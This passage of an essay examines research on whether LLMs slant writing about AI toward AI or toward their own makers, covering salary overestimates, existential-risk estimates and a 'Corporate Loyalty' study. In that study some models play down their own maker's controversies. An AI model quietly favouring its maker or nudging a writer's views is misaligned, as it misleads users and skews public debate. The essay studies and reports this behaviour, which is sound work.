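That last row is especially important in debates about AI safety, because the companies whose conduct and products people are arguing about also make the LLMs that many of those people write with. If a model were biased towards AI or its maker, it could slant posts by people who distrust the company. Biased writing assistants can also change a writer's opinion without her noticing.

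In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, posted on X during an argument over whether to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Ronacher writes that within minutes people had run the post through Pangram, which labeled it entirely AI-generated, and that Sacks replied that such detectors are bogus. Even if the label is correct, it isn't evidence that an LLM pushed his argument in any direction. To find out whether models favor one side, researchers have to compare what models write about AI with some standard.

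Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the five-item lists and was usually ranked first when it did. This may be good advice, and the researchers don't call it bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

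Next they had the models estimate salaries for 2,004 American jobs, half of them in AI, with each AI job matched to a non-AI job by occupation, state, industry and level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the standard wage for the AI jobs was only 2.7% higher than for the jobs they were matched with.

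One weakness of the salary result is that the researchers compared the estimates with the prevailing wage, an official standard rate, rather than with what employers actually paid. If employers pay AI specialists more than the standard rate, a model that estimates actual pay accurately will look biased. The third experiment avoids this problem by asking how many degrees and certificates university programmes had awarded. The models overestimated the figure for AI programmes about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree experiments.

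LLMs seem to overrate AI's popularity and rewards, but that doesn't mean they play down its dangers, since someone can believe that AI will transform the economy and also fear it. The bias also depends on how researchers test for it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models' stated trust in algorithms and human experts did not match the choices they made after seeing examples of how well each performed.

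In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 LLMs from 33 developers a question from an earlier survey about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction. The median estimate was 10%, and nearly all the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate.

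A one-in-ten risk would be a strange answer from models that developers had trained to reassure people, but the models may be repeating familiar survey figures. Their agreement is also a concern. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while human experts differ far more widely. If forum members ask an LLM for a sensible estimate before posting, their posts could show much less disagreement than the members really have, even if no company wanted that.

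The evidence that models favour their own makers is more worrying. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models respond to news stories about AI companies' controversies, and found that some played down their own maker's controversies more than those of other companies.

That doesn't show anyone intended it. *Corporate Loyalty* notes that a model can reflect its maker's views for many reasons, some unintentional. For example, a company's own account of a dispute may have ended up in its model's training text. The researchers also warn that the incentive to build in such loyalty grows as people use models for more important decisions.

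Models don't favour their makers on every task. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that LLMs would lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The question came with a post that tagged one of six AI companies or none. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, so any bias was against its maker.

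None of these experiments had an LLM draft or edit a post about AI safety, the case forum readers would most want to know about. Tsirtsis and colleagues found, on other subjects, that an LLM's answers to direct questions are a poor guide to how it edits. A fairly simple direct test would be to write the same criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have each company's model improve all three versions, and check whether each model softened the criticism of its own maker more than the other models did.

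Until somebody runs that test, it helps to know which model a writer used. LessWrong's blocks name the model, so a reader who sees Claude defending Anthropic can allow for possible bias. The EA Forum's labels show roughly how much of a post is AI-written but not which company's AI wrote it. On both forums, readers learn nothing about the model when an author restates its arguments in her own words. An author worried about bias can ask models from two competing companies the same question and look closely at anything that only one of them left out.
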